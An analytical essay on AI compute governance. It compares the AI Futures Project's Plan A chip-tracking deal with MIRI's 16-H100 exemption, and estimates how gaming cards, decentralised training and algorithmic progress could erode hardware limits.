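In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed AI scenarios, describes a deal between the United States and China to track almost every AI chip. Owners of ordinary devices would face no limit unless the combined computing power of all the world's phones and computers grew too large. By contrast, officials applying the US export rules classify gaming cards one model at a time, and inspectors under MIRI's agreement would count the chips in each cluster.

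### A deal to track AI chips

Plan A, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a year-by-year story of what governments should do. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction, in the post announcing it, *AI 2040*. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

AI development continues for much of that time. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that companies would train better models in monitored data centres during the early 2030s, under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop improving them at about the level of the most able humans, and use those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Scott Alexander is a blogger who wrote some of Plan A but is not a listed author.

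The two governments do not trust each other, so each must be able to see what the other's chips are doing. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, and the governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers. Officials would find existing chips by looking for data centres with very high electricity use, and trace the rest through sales records. All of these chips would then go to secure data centres open to the other side's auditors.

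The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox say in a summary of the plan that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

For every million H100-equivalents in a country, the missing 1.5 percent is 15,000, enough for more than 900 clusters of the size MIRI would exempt. Plan A assumes that a cheating government has hidden all the missing chips and is using them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The project estimates that the government would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the scenario does not delay superintelligence for much longer.

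*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower (80 percent confidence interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the same ratio holds for further cuts, an explosion that would take one year with all the chips would take roughly 26 years (range: 10 to 45) with hidden chips that have 1.5 percent of the computing power. Larsen says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

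Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a formal model of two rival countries and arrives at a much shorter period. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Joint, verified safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. The example does not fit Plan A exactly, because Plan A's frontier keeps moving until the mid-2030s, but the mechanism would apply to the pause that follows. Growth in consumer hardware could then shorten the response time in the same way as growth in hidden AI chips.

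### Which owners the plan would affect

Plan A is stricter on AI chips than MIRI's agreement. All AI chips would go to audited data centres, and Alexander mentions no exemption for small owners. A university laboratory with 16 H100s could keep them unmonitored under MIRI's limit, but under Plan A it would apparently have to give them up or move them.

Consumer hardware would face far looser rules. In a second essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander (2026) promises that nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. He writes that an H100 costs $40,000, so people can be fairly sure that any cheaper device does not contain that kind of chip.

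However, price is a poor guide to speed. Alexander also writes about combining hundreds of smaller chips to equal an H100. That is about right for phones, but three to five RTX 5090 gaming cards would also equal one, and Epoch AI puts their cost at under $2,500 each. Plan A therefore needs a clear boundary between AI chips and gaming cards as much as MIRI's agreement does, since an owner could hold any number of chips classed as consumer hardware.

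### Testing the 5 to 10 percent estimate

According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, but not doing so in secret.

Alexander does not specify the size of the model or how well the devices would work together. Suppose that the world has 5 billion smartphones with an average speed of 2 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and 1.5 billion PCs with an average of 10 trillion. These are round assumptions, and the second allows for the many PCs that have no gaming card. The total is

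5 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 + 1.5 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s,

or about 25 million H100-equivalents. Five to 10 percent of that is 1.3 to 2.5 million, which on paper is similar to the Colossus 2 data centre.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the size of a frontier model at roughly 10^27 FLOP in November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). To complete that many operations in nine months, the devices would have to perform 4.2 × 10^19 useful operations per second. The number of devices needed depends on their utilisation. The last column shows how many RTX 5090s could do the same work at the same utilisation, using 16-bit numbers and 32-bit totals.

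| Utilisation | Share of the world's consumer computing power | Average devices needed | RTX 5090s needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 22 million | 400,000 |
| 10% | 1.7% | 110 million | 2 million |
| 3% | 5.6% | 370 million | 6.7 million |
| 2% | 8.4% | 550 million | 10 million |

Plan A's estimate is thus consistent with a utilisation of about 2 to 3 percent, compared with the 50 percent that Scher and colleagues assume for clusters. Such a low figure is plausible because phones have little memory, they overheat and run down their batteries under constant load, and home internet connections are slow. Alexander likewise says that delays and memory problems make small chips far less useful than their speeds suggest.

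But the estimate depends on that utilisation figure. If better methods raised utilisation to 10 percent, fewer than 2 percent of the world's devices would be enough. The estimate also seems to be for a model of roughly today's size. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, a run at the end of 2028 would take about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. To complete it in nine months, 10 percent of today's devices would need a utilisation of more than 40 percent.

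The last column of the table points to a more serious weakness. A government would have no reason to enlist average phones if it could stockpile fast gaming cards, perhaps millions of them by IAPS's estimate. Two million RTX 5090s are only 0.03 percent of the assumed number of devices, and with good engineering they might reach a utilisation of 10 percent or more. They would still be hard to hide in one place, because even 400,000 cards, at more than 500 watts each, would use over 200 megawatts, as much as a very large data centre. Spreading them over many sites would make them harder to find but would also slow training.

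### The largest decentralised training run

So far, developers have trained only much smaller models on scattered hardware. Alexander wrote in 2026 that the largest successful decentralised run had reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Even that run used AI chips, spread across different places. He considers this strong evidence that the method is uneconomic, because AI chips are scarce and expensive, and developers would use something cheaper if it worked.

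The argument holds under current conditions, but Plan A would change them. A developer who can rent a data centre has little reason to put up with slow connections, but one excluded from every data centre might accept a run that was ten times less efficient.

Whether 0.1 percent is reassuring also depends on which models a government wants to prevent. A thousandth of 10^27 FLOP is 10^24, the threshold at which MIRI's agreement would ban a training run. A thousandth of Grok 4's training compute is half that. Decentralised training is therefore already a problem for someone who accepts MIRI's ceiling, though still a distant one for someone worried about frontier models.

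### The trigger at twice current production

Plan A allows for the possibility that consumer hardware will not stay harmless. Alexander reports that it would do nothing about phones, laptops or gaming PCs unless production seemed on course to reach about twice current levels. The options would then include restricting production through tradable permits, redesigning consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or both. He adds that governments might instead tax the devices.

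Doubling production would not immediately double the world's stock of devices, because people replace their phones and computers over several years, so acting on the forecast would give governments some warning. Once the stock had doubled in computing power, 2.5 to 5 percent of it could train the same frontier model. Even if the whole increase came from faster chips, that share would be at least 160 million devices. The trigger therefore leaves a wide safety margin against a secret attempt to use ordinary people's devices, but a smaller one against a stockpile of the fastest cards.

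According to Alexander, consumer computing power would double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, which implies growth of about 8 percent a year. AI computing capacity has grown much faster, by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

The date may be too late. Alexander writes in the same essay that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 percent a year. If that held for consumer chips, the same annual spending would buy twice as much computing power after two years. The fastest gaming cards have improved more slowly. The RTX 5090 has a 27 percent higher TPP than the RTX 4090, which went on sale 27 months earlier. At that pace, speeds would double in six or seven years, so the trigger would come in about 2033 even if sales did not grow.

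A treaty organisation would also have to measure the total, which would require sales figures for phones, PCs and consoles, and a rule for adding up their speeds. Epoch AI's sales estimates include Nvidia's main AI chips but leave out gaming cards, although Epoch AI notes that some AI developers use them.

An economic boom could bring the trigger forward by years. Plan A predicts that the economy will grow by tens of percent a year, and at times by more than 100 percent, as millions and then billions of AI systems take over work. In the scenario, the US government pays every citizen a dividend linked to the production of computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Most of that computing power would be in monitored data centres, but people with so much money would probably buy more and better devices. If consumer production grew by 50 percent a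 year, it would double in 21 months.

Better training methods would have the same effect as more hardware, but the trigger for government action does not include them. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress. One year at that rate would cut the share of devices needed from 5–10 percent to about 2–3 percent, a bigger change than the doubling that would set off the trigger.

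Plan A would make this problem worse in one respect. It requires companies to publish the research behind their models, so a secret project with a warehouse of gaming cards would have the best available methods. When a reader warned about efficient algorithms running on modest hardware, the AI Futures Project replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The reader answered that the plan omits the strongest way to slow it, which is to penalize sharing new discoveries. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think such penalties have drawbacks, including less public understanding of the risks.

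### The surveillance objection

Many critics said that Plan A's chip rules would lead to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the rules resemble those the US applies to controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them must register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors in the state can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, and few people think that the rules have created a police state.

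Alexander concedes that they are a great nuisance to doctors and patients, who sometimes face severe shortages. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He guesses that the AI chip industry would go from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for how annoying its regulations are, and that chip prices might rise by a few percent.

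The comparison with medicine rules works well for factories and data centres, but it is less comforting for individuals, because those rules record every patient who fills a prescription. Plan A avoids a similar record of people who buy computers only as long as gaming cards do not count as AI chips.

He also points out that the Trump administration introduced similar checks on chip customers in January 2026 and that hardly anyone objected. But those conditions apply to exports to China, whereas Plan A would regulate AI chips everywhere, including those that Americans sell to one another.

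Some online replies came from people who build powerful computers at home. One had used cheap second-hand server parts and worried more about losing access to these than about laptops. The concern is justified, because under Plan A the owner of an AI chip would need government permission to resell it, so hobbyists could no longer freely get old data-centre chips. Others disliked chips that restrict what their owners may compute. Such restrictions would start only after the trigger, but they would then directly affect ordinary buyers.

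*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) makes a stronger case, more about the use of AI than the ownership of chips. Under Plan A, governments could physically access the unencrypted text passing through the data centres that run AI models. Some services would guarantee not to store users' conversations, but the plan caps their computing power. Worldwide, 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve consumers with a full guarantee and 100 million with a partial one, while up to 100 billion, a million times the fully guaranteed amount, could run with no guarantee.

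After 2030, the two countries would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone may download. People who wanted the best models would have to use monitored computers, and the critic sees nothing in the plan to stop either government from dropping the privacy guarantee. On the assumptions used above, the world's phones and PCs have about 250 times as much computing power as the fully private services would. People would mainly use these devices to run AI without being watched, so any later restriction on consumer hardware would reduce privacy more than Alexander's comparison with medicines suggests.

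One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private use. The author also argued that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would control the most advanced AI. Another commenter doubted that this would protect anyone, since the governments negotiating the deal could agree to leave out the privacy rules. That objection is hard to answer because the chip tracking serves both governments' interests, while the privacy guarantee mostly serves people outside the negotiations.

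Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complained that an elite would cap the world's computing power and create "state-administered scarcity rents". The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answered that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research, and that anyone could inspect the evidence for a ban. Publishing the evidence would make arbitrary bans harder, but buyers would still pay more if governments limited the supply of consumer hardware.

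The dispute is partly about whether superintelligence is coming. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the responses. The writer Ramez Naam accepted that the plan has anti-authoritarian aims but called its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and contrary to the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. Naam would reconsider given evidence that AI might improve very suddenly and escape control. Mowshowitz replied that it is unreasonable to equate limits on computing power with the worst governments in history, and that critics should compare Plan A with what would happen without it.

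Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would side with the critics if AI were a normal technology, but would be closer to Plan A if superintelligence were due by 2030. Unsure which is true, he suggested that both camps agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Plan A's trigger for consumer hardware is similar because it postpones the burden until production figures show a need. Mowshowitz doubts that people would honour such commitments, because they have ignored many earlier warning signs about AI.

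### What a world total catches and what it misses

The table applies MIRI's limit and Plan A, as Alexander describes it, to the same holdings. It assumes that gaming cards count towards MIRI's limit but are not AI chips under Plan A.

| Holding | MIRI's limit of 16 H100s | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s in a university laboratory | Exempt | Must go to a licensed data centre |
| 40 RTX 5090s in an internet café | Monitored | No restriction |
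| 1,000 RTX 5090s in a warehouse | Monitored | No restriction |
| 100 million gaming PCs in separate homes | Exempt | No restriction, but they raise the world total |

A limit on cluster size does not restrict the number of small owners. If every household bought a PC as fast as an H100, each household would still be far below MIRI's limit, but the PCs together could train a very large model. Officials who tracked the world's total computing power would notice this growth early and could act through a few manufacturers, without inspecting homes.

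A world total does not show who holds the hardware. The warehouse in the table has less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the world's consumer computing power, so adding or removing it would not noticeably change the total. In 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit accumulation and at 50 percent utilisation, its 1,000 cards could perform 10^24 operations in about eight weeks and 10^27 in 150 years.

Plan A can ignore such a warehouse because it aims to stop secret projects from reaching the frontier, while MIRI wants to prevent much smaller runs. If 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices can perform 10^27 operations, then a thousandth of those devices, roughly 300,000 to 650,000, can reach MIRI's ban threshold in the same time. A popular volunteer computing project might enlist that many, so counting the world's devices together could not be enough to enforce a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

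Neither approach does much about people who run models on their own machines. Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, although the gap may be wider in everyday use because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would eventually end the supply of new ones, but people could keep any model they had downloaded before the ban took effect.

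## How quickly a fixed allowance would become unsafe

A gaming PC with one RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 of an H100, so it could become almost 38 times as fast before it exceeded MIRI's limit. Faster gaming cards would use up that margin even if the limit stayed fixed. Better training methods would also use it up, because regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to stop people from training the same models with less computing power.

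Better AI methods make the largest exempt cluster more capable even if its owner never buys another chip. Faster chips make such a cluster cheaper and more common, until ordinary PCs exceed the allowance and need inspection. They do not make it more dangerous, because 16 H100-equivalents perform the same number of operations per second whichever chips supply them.

### How fast gaming cards improve

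Nvidia's specifications for its last three top gaming cards show uneven growth. The speeds exclude the gain from skipping zeros.

| Card | On sale | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 142 | 24 | 936 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 330 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 419 | 32 | 1,792 |

Speed rose 27 percent in the 27 months between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, or 11 percent a year. The previous generation's gain was about 50 percent a year, and the average over both is 28 percent a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a similar estimate from Epoch AI that the speed a dollar buys, for computing hardware in general, grows about 1.3-fold a year.

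Memory grew by 14 percent a year in the latest step, slightly more than speed did, but by only 7 percent a year since 2020. The 2026 shortage of memory chips could slow this growth, since gaming cards depend on the same few memory manufacturers as other computers.

The RTX 5090 is still Nvidia's fastest gaming card after almost two years. If speeds had grown by 35 percent a year since its launch, the top card would already be 0.75 times as fast as an H100. A successor released in January 2028 would need to be 2.5 times as fast as the RTX 5090 to catch up with that rate, but only 37 percent faster for growth to continue at 11 percent a year.

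The time a card needs to reach a limit is

years = ln(limit ÷ card) ÷ ln(yearly growth),

where ln is the natural logarithm, and growth of 35 percent a year is entered as 1.35. For a card worth 0.42 of an H100 and a limit of 16, that gives 3.64 ÷ 0.30, or 12 years. The next table starts with the RTX 5090 as the fastest card. It includes 35 percent as a fast case, above the average since 2020.

| Yearly growth in speed | Years to reach 1 H100 | Years to reach 8 H100s | Years to reach 16 H100s |
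|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 8 | 28 | 35 |
| 28% | 3.5 | 12 | 15 |
| 35% | 3 | 10 | 12 |

Scher and colleagues want governments to monitor sales of hardware more powerful than one H100. This threshold would be the first to cause problems, because a single top gaming card would exceed it within three to eight years. A single card would take much longer to reach the sixteen-H100 limit. A PC with four cards would reach that limit about 13 years sooner than a PC with one at the slow rate, and five years sooner at the fast rate. Rating the cards by their speed with 32-bit totals would halve their score and delay each date by seven years at the slow rate or two at the fast rate.

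The memory condition could take effect before the speed limit. If memory grew 14 percent a year, a single card would have more than 1,280 gigabytes after 29 years, six years before it reached the speed limit at the recent rate of growth in speed. If memory grew 7 percent a year, its average since 2020, it would take 56 years to pass 1,280 gigabytes.

Price is a weaker barrier. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, but 38 RTX 5090s, at Epoch AI's price of under $2,500 each, cost less than $95,000. If speed per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, the same speed will cost about $7,000 in ten years. A hobbyist could then exceed the limit for that price, long before a single card would at the slower growth rates.

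### Where the threefold estimate comes from

According to Scher and colleagues, algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. They take this figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That study used results for 231 language models published up to 2023. Its researchers recorded each model's number of weights, amount of training data, publication date and error in predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection.

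They began with a formula that other researchers had found to describe how error falls as models grow:

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results. To represent improvements in methods, they assumed that each year has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors. A newer model behaves like an older one with more weights and data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the product of the two factors gives the yearly saving in FLOP. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

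"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, using the preferred version of its statistical model, that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The ten best versions together gave almost the same central estimate but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

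Part of the uncertainty arises because developers improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues found no saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also caution that their work gives no compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

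If a threefold yearly fall continued, the technical body would have to divide the limit by three each year to keep the risk constant. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.59 after three. After 3.3 years it would be 0.42 of an H100, equivalent to a single RTX 5090.

At that point, the owner of one gaming PC could train, in the same time, whatever the owner of 16 H100s could train at the start. That would not necessarily make the PC dangerous, because MIRI set the original limit with some safety margin. If danger begins only at the level of Grok 4, the margin is large, since 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years for a run of that size with today's methods. If methods improved threefold a year, 16 H100s could match that run in one year of training after a little over six years of progress, and one RTX 5090 could do so after about ten. MIRI does not know where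 the danger begins, so either date could be the relevant one.

### Faster estimates

Several newer estimates are higher than threefold. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines models' scores on many tests with the computing used to train them, and estimates that the computing needed for the same capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the limit would shrink to one RTX 5090 in two years.

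*The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026), gives estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The high figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which considers how quickly the computing needed to match an existing capability declines. At that rate, the limit would fall to one gaming card after 11 months.

A small group with unmonitored chips would be trying to catch up, so the high estimate is relevant to an allowance. But some of the saving may depend on larger models. A later developer can train on text written by a stronger model, and the developer's total does not include the computing used to train that model. A pause on new frontier models would gradually remove this advantage, although existing models would remain available.

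Estimates based on pairs of models are also very sensitive to release dates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its statistical estimates by looking for newer models that match the capabilities of older ones with less computing. It warns that careless use of this method could produce an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. This would happen if a model needed a fifth as much computing as one released a month earlier, and someone assumed the same improvement every month.

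*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. With the data restricted to open models and the fall in hardware prices removed, the decline was about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which compares this with Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold. The agreement with Ho and colleagues is weaker support than it seems, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a model, while their study measures the cost of training one.

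The disagreement also matters for forecasts of whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. In its model, learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether rapid self-improvement can sustain itself, more than all the other inputs together.

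### Whether small developers get the same gains

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for slower progress. The MIT researchers trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much computing each improvement saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the improvements overlapped, and a model with all of them achieved only 7.9-fold. Even with generous estimates for improvements the researchers did not test, the total stayed below 100-fold, far less than the 22,000-fold of Ho and colleagues.

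Their explanation is that the biggest improvements save more computing as training runs grow. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach one level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one, which takes a larger run. The other large improvement that depends on scale was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. They extrapolate that, for a typical notable model of 2023, all the improvements since 2012 together reduced the computing needed 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the reduction over a decade may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small ones.

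This would give a hardware allowance little protection, even though its users are small developers by definition. One RTX 5090 at 50 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic performs up to 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. Gundlach and colleagues use the same amount for a notable model of 2023, the scale at which they find the 3,360-fold saving. Sixteen H100s perform almost 40 times as much. The owner of an exempt cluster would therefore benefit from most of the improvements that the MIT researchers studied, missing only those that need even larger runs.

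The MIT study also has the weakness of relying on extrapolation. Its largest models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the 3,360-fold figure is right only if the trend continues far beyond the experiments. The study covers methods up to 2023 and omits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for its answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current estimates of algorithmic progress assume the same gains at every scale, and calls for separate estimates at several scales.

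A public contest gives a much faster rate for small models. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed standard on eight H100s, the allowance Yudkowsky and Soares suggested. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, which summarizes a note by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that the record time fell by a factor of 31 between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year. The time also falls when better software keeps the chips busier, so the saving in FLOP was probably smaller. Participants could also tune their methods to one narrow task. Even so, progress at small scale does not appear to have stopped.

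Gundlach and colleagues point out that if an improvement saves more computing at larger scale, the measured saving grows as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything. A series of ever larger modern models appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. A historical rate of threefold a year could therefore overstate the improvement that an owner whose hardware stays the same can expect.

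A pause might slow progress for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computing could substantially slow the discovery of better algorithms, because some algorithms look unimpressive until they are tried in a large run. Davidson (2026) also thinks, in *Updates from METR report*, that progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow, though he counts METR's claim that it could foresee no bottlenecks as evidence against this.

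### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI released data suggesting that progress had accelerated. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are on unseen text. Pachocki proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on progress.

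Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022), all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI. A single line could not describe the whole period, so they fitted two that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

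The analysis plots loss against release date, and loss can fall because of better methods, larger training runs or both, so this does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times as fast. The owner of an exempt cluster could copy better methods but not a larger training run. An analyst would also need to know the FLOP used to train each model to work out how quickly an allowance was becoming unsafe.

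A backlog may also have contributed to the steep line. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on an online forum, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years before the change. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary improvements and a lot of unused computing power within a few months, and the line would flatten once the backlog was used up. Too few models came after the break to rule this out yet.

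Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes recent models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and noted that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

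For an allowance, this gap may be more important than the change in slope. Someone with 16 H100s cannot pretrain a frontier model, but can download one and reach MIRI's post-training limit after training it for 73 days. Improvements in reinforcement learning would increase what those 73 days can achieve, and estimates based on pretraining loss would miss that increase. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. A limit on hardware could have the same effect on anyone who keeps an exempt cluster.

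### How long sixteen H100s would last

Both trends can go into one formula. If the necessary FLOP falls by a factor *a* each year and the fastest gaming card becomes *h* times as fast, a limit that holds the risk constant meets the fastest card after

years = ln(16 ÷ 0.42) ÷ (ln *a* + ln *h*).

The table applies this to the estimates above. The last two rates, for a pause in which a research ban mostly works, are assumptions because nobody has measured progress during such a pause.

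| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Source of the rate | Cards stay the same | Cards 11% faster a year | Cards 35% faster a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | Highest in Barnett's range | 11 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.5 years |
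| 1.3-fold | Assumption | 14 years | 10 years | 6.5 years |
| 1.1-fold | Assumption | 38 years | 18 years | 9 years |

While research continues freely, the speed of gaming cards hardly matters. Even the slowest published rate in the table uses up the margin within five years, and freezing card speeds would add at most 17 months. If methods improve by only 10 or 30 percent a year, hardware matters about as much as methods do, and the difference between slow and fast growth in card speed changes how long the margin lasts by several years.

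The margin would last through a 20-year pause only if methods and cards together improved by no more than 20 percent a year. If cards kept gaining 11 percent a year, methods could improve by only 8 percent a year. All estimates of past progress in language models are well above that.

A fixed allowance would stay safe for longer if the only concern were models at Grok 4's level. If methods improved 1.3-fold a year, it would take 26 years before 16 H100s could complete an equivalent run in one year. At 2.1-fold, it would take about nine years. The owner could shorten both periods by starting early and letting a run continue for several years.

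### Running models on a gaming card

Models that can run on a gaming PC have followed the frontier closely, with a lag that Epoch AI puts at 6 to 12 months overall. A March 2026 copy of Epoch's data page, kept by Longterm Wiki, gives a lag of seven months for the period since the RTX 5090 came out. For that card, Epoch includes models with up to 40 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, a model of the maximum size takes up 20 gigabytes, which leaves some of the card's memory free for the text the model is working on.

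Epoch AI compared this with its earlier estimate that open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by 5 to 22 months. Fitting a model onto one card therefore seems to add little delay, at least on the tests.

The seven-month lag applies to running models on a gaming PC. A company trained the small model on many chips, so the lag does not mean that a PC can train what a data centre trained seven months earlier. MIRI's agreement limits training but lets people run existing models on unmonitored hardware.

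But the lag shows how little time governments would have after a mistake. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If a company trained a dangerous model before the pause began, and others could match it in a small open model at the recent pace, gaming PCs could run an equally capable model within a year. Inspectors would then have to control who runs models as well as who trains them. Barnett thinks this would be so much harder that governments should prevent anyone from training such a model.

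### What the calculations leave out

All these dates are based only on operations per second, not memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 2 billion weights during training, and 16 H100s can hold one of about 80 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. An owner can move some of the data to the computer's main memory, but this slows training.

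Better methods may not reduce the need for memory as quickly as the need for FLOP. In every comparison of an older and a newer model that Ho and colleagues published, better use of data contributed six to eight times as much as better use of weights. If that continued, a gaming PC would run short of memory before speed, and 3.3 years would be too early an estimate for a single card. Epoch AI's finding is evidence against this, because models with 40 billion weights can now do what only much larger ones could do before, although some of the small models probably learned from large ones.

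The estimates also combine the effects of better algorithms and better data. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed less text because their algorithms used it more efficiently or because the text itself was better. The difference matters in a pause because a ban on algorithm research might still let people improve data. Anyone can copy a good data set, and owners of exempt hardware could use existing models to generate more data.

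The dates are too early for someone working alone who has to invent their own method, because the calculations count only the final run. Developers normally make many trial runs before a large one, to choose the settings and find mistakes. On a single card, these trials would leave little computing power for the final run. The calculations do fit someone who copies a proven method. A network of hobbyists could also share the trials, as participants in the NanoGPT contest do.

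Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary computing 7.2-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Another 7.2-fold improvement would immediately cut a constant-risk limit from 16 H100s to 2.2, and a second would cut it to 0.31, below one RTX 5090. A single improvement at the top of the interval would also cut it below one RTX 5090. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks that a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI systems contributing to the discoveries. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about such jumps because they might come with little warning, whereas steady threefold progress would give governments time to see that the agreement was becoming unstable.

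## Ways to keep the allowance safe over decades

Governments could respond to better training methods and faster gaming cards by lowering the limit, restricting research, taxing or redesigning the devices people buy, or monitoring those devices.

### Lowering the limit

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, could immediately change how large an exempt cluster can be if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

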